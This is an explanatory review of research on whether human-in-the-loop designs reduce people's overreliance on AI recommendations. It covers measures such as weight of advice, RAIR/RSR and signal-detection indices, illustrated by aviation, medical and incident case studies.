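# Do human-in-the-loop designs reduce overreliance on AI recommendations? Measures, experiments and study designs

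## What overreliance is, and what a human in the loop is supposed to prevent

Many organisations that use AI recommendations have a human-in-the-loop design, in which a person must decide, approve or be able to intervene before an AI output takes effect. For example, a radiologist rechecks a scan that software has marked, or a programmer allows or blocks a command that a coding assistant is about to run. The person is there to catch the AI's mistakes but often accepts them instead, which researchers call overreliance. They have studied it since the 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits.

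On 9 December 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after a weapon-detection system from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. According to TechSpot, the software sends footage to analysts at the company's monitoring centre, who must confirm an alert before they notify a school or the police. The analysts confirmed this one, as Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) recounts, and the school went into lockdown. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County...* (2025) quotes a police report that the boy held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", and adds that officers recognised a band instrument when they looked at the security cameras themselves.

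For testing purposes, overreliance means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong, as the analysts did. Underreliance means rejecting one that is right, as an analyst would by dismissing an alert about a real rifle. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones, case by case. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts giving a system a task it should not have as overreliance, but the narrower definition is easier to score. Older work on automation calls overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", which are Parasuraman and Riley's terms.

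Overreliance is an event that one can count. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is one possible cause of it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) combines the cause and the result by defining automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. An analyst who saw the alert and barely glanced at the footage before approving it would have shown automation bias. An analyst who studied the footage, saw a boy in camouflage with something long at his shoulder and took it for a rifle would simply have misjudged a hard image. Both approvals count as overreliance, but a researcher couldn't identify the cause from a single approval.

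Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of someone else's actions, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. People's beliefs about a system, and surveys of those beliefs, can therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

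### Commission, omission and complacency

The pilots made an error of commission, which means they followed a wrong automated directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the automation does not flag a problem and the person misses it too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds in one experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and most later work on overreliance still uses their distinction in some form. Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives fuller figures.

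Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, 100 events in all. Half the students had only the gauges and map, while the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this second group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. These students could therefore catch any error the aid made by checking the gauges and map.

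The aid was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no directive, and on another six it gave one that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a directive, or 41%, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Since the events were identical, the aid's presence is the only plausible cause of the gap. Commission errors were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain this, since students guessed on average that about 82% of its directives were right, and 94% were.

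In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with a very reliable aid gave more correct responses over the whole session than students without one (88.67 out of 100 against 83.68). The researchers write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with the aid, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Aided students got about eleven more events right when the aid was correct and about six fewer when it failed. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates would probably change, though, since people who meet more failures have more reason to look at the gauges. Overreliance can therefore be severe even when a system improves its users' average performance, and counting only wrong acceptances would miss that improvement.

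The unaided students showed that the gauges were easy enough to watch, so the usual explanation for the omission errors is complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less when it is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Students in Skitka's simulator worked under these conditions. A student who checked every directive would have found about 94 in 100 correct, and each check meant looking away from the moving target, so checking less was fairly reasonable. For the same reason, people can become less watchful as a system becomes more accurate.

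This account fits badly with the finding that students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others. Any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly go to the joystick. Skitka also found more errors of both kinds among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, which suggests that some of them were trying less hard rather than shifting their effort elsewhere.

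Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors of either kind in Skitka's experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews were students working alone and half were pairs, in which the co-pilot was told to help monitor the instruments. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not help either. These results count against the assumption that two people will notice what one person misses. They do not prove that second reviewers are useless, because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and a comparison of 48 crews with 48 could miss a modest benefit.

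In North Dakota, a facial recognition match led to an arrest even though several people were involved. Software used in the city of West Fargo linked Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, to the photograph on a fake ID from a bank fraud. According to PPC Land, a detective in neighbouring Fargo wrote that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. A judge signed the warrant. Lipps spent more than five months in jail, until her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee and the authorities dismissed the charges. Fargo's police chief later admitted, in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), that his detectives had wrongly assumed the surveillance photographs had also gone through the software. His department told CNN that it had also taken investigative steps independent of AI, as Sottile reports in *Police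 used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*. West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody, for lack of evidence, so the two departments differed in how they handled the software's output.

### Ways of putting a person in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers arrangements that have little in common except that a person is involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. Seven arrangements matter most for the study of overreliance.

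- In a recommendation-first design, the person sees the AI's answer before recording any judgment. The ZeroEyes analysts work this way.
- In a judgment-first design, the person records an answer, then sees the AI's, and then may revise.
- With advice on request, the person works alone and sees the AI's answer only after asking for it.
- With approval of each action, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files or making payments) halts before a step until the user allows or blocks it. The request on the screen is an approval prompt.
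- With approval of a plan, the agent lists its intended steps, the user accepts or changes the list once, and the agent then proceeds without further requests.
- With monitoring, the system acts without asking while a person watches and has the power to stop it.
- With routing, the system settles most cases alone and passes only some to a person, for instance those on which its confidence is low.

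These designs leave room for different errors. A recommendation-first display shows people a possibly wrong answer as they start to judge, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Judgment-first designs try to remove that influence, but they add work to every case. Approval prompts can come so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. When users approve a plan, the agent may later depart from it. Monitoring and routing mostly allow errors of omission, because the person monitoring waits for a sign of trouble that may never appear, and nobody looks at a case that the system wrongly settles by itself.

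### What a test has to compare

Overreliance requires a person who could have rejected the AI's recommendation. It usually occurs with a human in the loop, so it makes little sense to treat the person's presence as the solution. Without that person, there is no overreliance by definition, but every wrong output takes effect. We therefore can't say whether a human in the loop reduces overreliance without specifying the alternative.

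A human-in-the-loop design can be compared with three baselines. Comparing it with another design shows whether the change alters how often people accept wrong recommendations. Comparing it with the person alone shows whether the advice leads people to make mistakes they would not otherwise make. For Oviedo, this would mean showing analysts the footage with no alert attached. Comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person contributes anything.

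The last two can be calculated from Skitka's figures. The students scored 83.68 out of 100 alone and 88.67 with the aid. A machine that carried out the aid's directives would have scored 88. The person in the loop thus added less than one correct response, even with perfect instruments on the screen. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but got about five events wrong that the aid had got right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three increasingly demanding aims of oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which person and AI together do better than either alone. On these numbers, the students achieved some error detection and almost no synergy.

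A design can cut overreliance just by making people suspicious of the AI. If the ZeroEyes analysts rejected every alert, they would never again mistake a clarinet for a gun, but they would also dismiss every real rifle. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people accept fewer wrong recommendations separately from whether they have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

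Lawmakers have already assumed that human oversight can work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues list vigilance against automation bias among the capacities the Act expects of overseers. The requirement does not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems under Annex I, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

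Ben Green objected in 2022 that oversight rules assume abilities people lack, and Gaube and colleagues cite him for the point that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. Skitka's second experiment gives the objection some support. One group of students received training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, which is close to the vigilance the Act expects. On average, they followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. They still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the training did not change how many events they missed.

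## How overreliance is measured

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, which was 65% in Skitka's flight simulator. Computing this rate only requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, but the rate alone is a poor guide to whether a design works.

A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same error without it. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a faint tumour on a scan that the software has also cleared. Her report counts towards the overreliance rate, even if she would have written the same report without the software. Skitka's unaided students rarely missed an event, but few tasks are as easy as reading a gauge. In most experiments, people would have made some of the same errors without the AI.

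The rate also leaves out correct recommendations, so a design that makes people reject every recommendation scores a perfect 0%. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test of people working with an AI assistant "rewards suspicion" if it scores only caught errors.

### Measures that need a first judgment

Researchers can separate the AI's influence from the person's own errors by recording the person's answer before and after they see the recommendation, as judgment-first designs do. This procedure comes from older research on human advice, where the decision-maker is called the "judge" and the source of advice is called the "advisor".

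The switch fraction shows how often people give up their own answer for the AI's:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which shows how far people move towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so a high score could mean that people sensibly relied on a very good system or that they uncritically followed a bad one.

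Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add correctness with a pair of measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on each. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives a narrow overreliance rate, which is how often people gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

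Neither denominator includes cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because, when all the answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This is reasonable, but an AI that confirms a person's mistake may stop them from checking it again, and these measures cannot capture that harm.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. One group saw only the classifier's prediction, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the prediction. RAIR was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 69.5% with highlighting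 and 71.9% without, a difference well within chance.

They interpret the RSR of 72% in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two measures together suggest that this group mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. The group switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements where it was right and about 28% of those where it was wrong. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, so participants may have had a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. Neither measure means much alone, because a high RSR can come from rarely switching and a high RAIR from usually deferring to the AI.

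All these measures require a recorded first judgment, which people in a recommendation-first group never give. Asking them for one would turn the design into judgment-first, the design that many experiments compare it with. Researchers who compare the two designs must therefore use the final decisions that both groups make on the same right and wrong recommendations. A third group that works without AI shows how many of the errors people would have made alone.

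Researchers can also use such a control group to estimate how often people accepted advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the change that the advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. Suppose 70% of people answer a case correctly when working alone, and 49% do so in a group that sees a wrong recommendation. Accuracy fell by 21 points out of a possible 70, so the estimated acceptance rate is 30%. This rate is a group average, so it doesn't identify who changed their mind. It also assumes that the two groups are alike and that the advice pushes nobody away from the answer it favours.

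### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates skill at spotting wrong recommendations from wariness of all recommendations. For reliance on AI, "accept" is the response and "the AI is right" is the signal. The hit rate H is the share of right recommendations that people accept. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong ones they accept, which is the simple overreliance rate again. The formulas are:

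d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero when people accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, and it grows as they accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. The criterion, c, is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

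In a hypothetical study, people review an AI's recommendations on 100 cases under design A or design B. The AI is right on 80 cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
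| Correct final answers | 82 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | −1.08 | −0.29 |

For design A, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.70) is 0.52. Their difference is 1.12, and minus half their sum is −1.08. For design B, the two z values are 0.84 and −0.25.

Design B cuts overreliance from 70% to 40%, but people using it are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They accept six fewer wrong recommendations but reject twelve more right ones. Accuracy therefore falls from 82% to 76%, below the 80% that the AI would have achieved alone.

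Design B could still be the better choice in some places. If a wrong acceptance does more than twice as much harm as a wrong rejection, six fewer of the one outweigh twelve more of the other. B would also give more correct answers if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time and people kept accepting at the same rates. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how often errors occur and on the stakes. Adapted to accepting recommendations, it is:

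β = (chance that the AI is wrong / chance that it is right) × (stake when it is wrong / stake when it is right)

Each stake is the difference in value between the correct and the incorrect response. People should accept a recommendation when the evidence they see is at least β times as likely if the AI is right as if it is wrong. With equal stakes and an AI that is right 80% of the time, β is 0.25. For someone with a d′ of about 1.1, this gives a criterion of about −1.25, at which they would accept roughly three-quarters of the wrong recommendations. A person who cared only about the number of correct answers should thus overrely slightly more than people do under design A. Some overreliance comes with using a good system when one cannot easily tell where it fails, and only better discrimination can reduce it without leading people to reject more correct recommendations.

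*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide this distinction. In its experiment, adding explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against treating the gain as an improvement in telling the two apart. If people accept slightly more advice, whether right or wrong, a score that pools all cases will rise whenever the AI is usually right.

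When researchers compute discrimination (d′) from final decisions, it includes people's own skill at the task. Someone who ignores the AI and answers 80% of two-option cases correctly will agree with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Their d′ is 1.68, higher than under either design above. The unaided baseline shows how skilled people are without the AI. Where first judgments exist, *Beyond AI advice* uses only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In a two-option task, the hit rate then equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR.

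If a person accepts all or none of the recommendations of one kind, z becomes infinite, which is more likely when there are few recommendations. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that replaces each rate with (acceptances + 0.5) / (recommendations + 1). This can distort the result when there are far more right recommendations than wrong ones. With 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations, someone who rejects everything gets a corrected d′ of about −0.5, even though they treated both kinds alike. Studies can also differ in which event they count as the signal. Peh and colleagues treat the error as the signal and correcting it as the response, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

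### What mistaken reliance costs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation but measure it in payoffs, such as correct answers or money. They object to judging reliance by whether each accepted answer turned out to be right. A doctor who follows a system far more accurate than she is has decided sensibly, even when the system is wrong. They define overreliance as choosing the AI's answer more often than an ideal decision-maker would when the person and the AI disagree. People can therefore overrely by this definition but not by the case-by-case one, or the other way round.

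Their method compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did.
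- The observed score is what the participants achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI could add, and it serves as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a person and an AI agree on 70 of 100 two-option cases and are right on 65 of those. In the 30 cases where they disagree, the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. Always following the AI gives 85 correct answers, which is the baseline, while always knowing whom to believe would give 95. The person sides with the AI in 24 of the disagreements, 17 times rightly and 7 times wrongly, and also scores 85. If they had chosen those 24 cases perfectly, they would have accepted all 20 of the AI's right answers and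 only four wrong ones, for a score of 91. Of the 10 answers between the baseline and the best possible score, the person loses four by accepting the AI's answer too often (a reliance loss of 4/10) and six by accepting it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 6/10).

Discrimination loss is measured against a benchmark that always chooses correctly between the person's judgment and the AI's, which nobody could match. When every case is unique, as with written documents, researchers cannot tell from the data how predictable the right answer was. Guo and colleagues treat it as fully predictable in their main calculations, so some of the loss they attribute to poor discrimination may be unavoidable. They report the same conclusions with a cruder benchmark that groups similar cases, so their comparisons between kinds of loss seem more reliable than the exact amounts.

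A reanalysis of three earlier experiments sometimes changed the explanation of what had gone wrong. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they encouraged overreliance. Participants did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all their loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. They needed information about which questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and being more sceptical in general would hardly have helped.

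In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again, and some gave an estimate before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the group that estimated first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the third experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. A human reviewer could therefore add almost nothing, however well the design worked.

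### What people look at, and what they say

Acceptance rates show what people decided but not how they decided it. To study how, researchers use process measures, such as how long a person takes, which pieces of evidence they open, and where they look. In Skitka's simulator, an eye tracker could have shown whether students who followed a wrong directive had looked at the gauge that contradicted it. For chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording follow-up questions and clicks on sources.

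Decision times, computer logs and eye-tracking records need careful interpretation, because more effort does not always mean better judgment. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision more often kept a right answer against wrong advice, but they also more often rejected advice that would have corrected them. That looks more like a general reluctance to accept advice than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. The extra time may not be the cause, since people probably take longer when they already doubt the AI. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links stretches of repeated scrolling with low overreliance when people summarise articles, but in trip planning it finds copying and pasting at both high and low overreliance. An eye tracker can show that someone looked at a gauge, but not whether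 they took in the number.

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than behavioural measures, but they are poor substitutes for them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of how much they relied on the AI correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. That behaviour was agreement in general rather than overreliance, and people who often agree with a good system may be relying on it appropriately. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighted words raised RAIR by nine points, while average trust in the AI hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

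Some studies measure only what people intend to do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures how willing participants say they would be to rely on the system in later decisions. Their answers can help a company choose software, but they may not match what people do. The pilots who said that a fire alert alone was insufficient had just shut down an engine because of one, so a study that reports only stated reliance can't show that a design reduces overreliance.

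### When no answer is correct

Every measure of overreliance so far requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) concerns personal and moral advice, where several answers may be defensible. Overreliance in the strict sense is undefined there, but researchers can still measure deference, which is how far people's choices follow the AI's advice.

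They do this by randomising which defensible option the AI favours. Suppose an employer has two equally qualified applicants, X and Y. An AI assistant recommends X to a random half of the managers and Y to the other half. Then:

deference = share choosing X when the AI favours X − share choosing X when the AI favours Y

If 70% of managers choose applicant X after a recommendation for X, and 40% do after a recommendation for applicant Y, deference is 30 percentage points. Randomly assigning the recommendations makes the two groups alike on average, so the managers' own preference for X cancels out. The method shows how much a biased assistant could steer its users, and whether a design such as judgment-first makes them harder to steer. It doesn't show that anyone chose badly, since both applicants were suitable. A trial with AI agents has used the same idea.

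Reliance is also hard to measure in conversation, because a user may accept only part of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation. For writing and coding, they suggest counting the words or suggestions that a user adopts. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, counting it as overreliance when someone uses the chatbot and fails to achieve what they wanted. This works where goals are clear and results arrive quickly. For a decision about a career or a marriage, the outcome could take years to appear and may depend mostly on luck and other people.

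### How inconsistent the measures are

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found only 22 that met their criteria. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate, but five of those did not report an underreliance rate. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show how people reached them.

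The review sorts the studies into three views of reliance. Ten take a "traditional" view, which compares only the AI's answer with the final one. Ten use the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two follow Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence did good or harm. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that approach expresses the influence in odds ratios instead of proportions. The same behaviour can get three different labels:

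| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

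A person who abandons a mistake because of good advice is thus relying appropriately on one view and "over-relying" on another.

The choice of denominator matters even more than the labels. Suppose the people in design A had first answered alone and got 60% of cases right, both where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, they would have started with the right answer on 12 and the same wrong answer as the AI on eight. To end up accepting 14 wrong recommendations, they might have kept those eight mistakes and switched to the AI's answer on six of the 12. The traditional overreliance rate is 14/20, or 70%. Using RSR, it is 6/12, or 50%. An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis gives another formula, which divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements. People would also have disagreed with the AI on 32 of the 80 cases where it was right,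 so the rate becomes 6/44, or 14%. A reader who saw "overreliance" of 70% in one paper and 14% in another could conclude that the second system was much safer. The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped.

Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and 20 had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice in at least part of the study. Researchers need these initial answers to calculate RAIR and RSR. But asking people to answer first is itself a design used partly in the hope of reducing overreliance, so the rates measured in most of these experiments may not hold for people who see the recommendation first, such as ZeroEyes analysts.

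## Experiments that measure overreliance under ordinary recommendation displays

Many systems show people the AI's answer and let them accept or reject it. How often people accept wrong answers varies across experiments with this kind of display. One group of radiologists lost most of their accuracy when the advice was wrong, while a group of dermatologists kept nearly all their own answers, including many that the AI could have corrected.

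### Wrong advice in medical diagnosis

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. A suggested category appeared with each image, and the radiologists believed that it came from a new AI product. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

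| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions includes both the help from the right ones and the harm from the wrong ones. The radiologists would probably have scored somewhere in between working alone.

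Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers' misses were errors of omission. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening service would normally see, and in a large Swedish trial, AI support increased cancer detection overall.

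A pathology experiment with a working AI produced a much lower figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 AI-assisted estimates.

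Those 560 estimates include cases in which this kind of error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share of right judgments that people gave up after wrong advice must therefore be higher than 7%. However, some of the 38 experts' answers might have changed without any AI. Someone who estimated 24% one day could easily estimate 27% a fortnight later, and the study would have needed a second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

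Experts also corrected 29 wrong judgments after seeing a right AI estimate. Judged by the 25% threshold, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But when the experts had unlimited time, the AI reduced their average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 points to 11.7.

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half the images. Experts gave up a correct judgment 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that this difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that time pressure made experts rely on the AI more in general. Their average score on a version of the weight of advice measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

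Doctors can also make mistakes when they are free to ignore the AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half versions to which the researchers had added serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

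Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Neither group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done unaided. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course gave any protection.

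### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer when they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

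In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last of these, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. The final column here is calculated from the other two:

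| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Financial incentives slightly helped people who saw the AI's answer. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without AI.

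In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked slightly less often than those without, 4.9 times versus 5.4 in one and 4.5 versus 5.3 in the other. They also gave more right answers. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this. Where they measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

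Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such reliance cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had little way of knowing that. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so people used to those models had some reason to expect a right answer. The fall in right answers is stronger evidence of harm. Across the experiments, people without money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so many must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

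Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether money made people better at recognising wrong advice or just more suspicious of the AI.

### Experts who kept their own answers

Dermatologists in Germany relied on AI much less. Küper, Lodde and colleagues recruited 223 of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, for *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made its rating wrong on five images.

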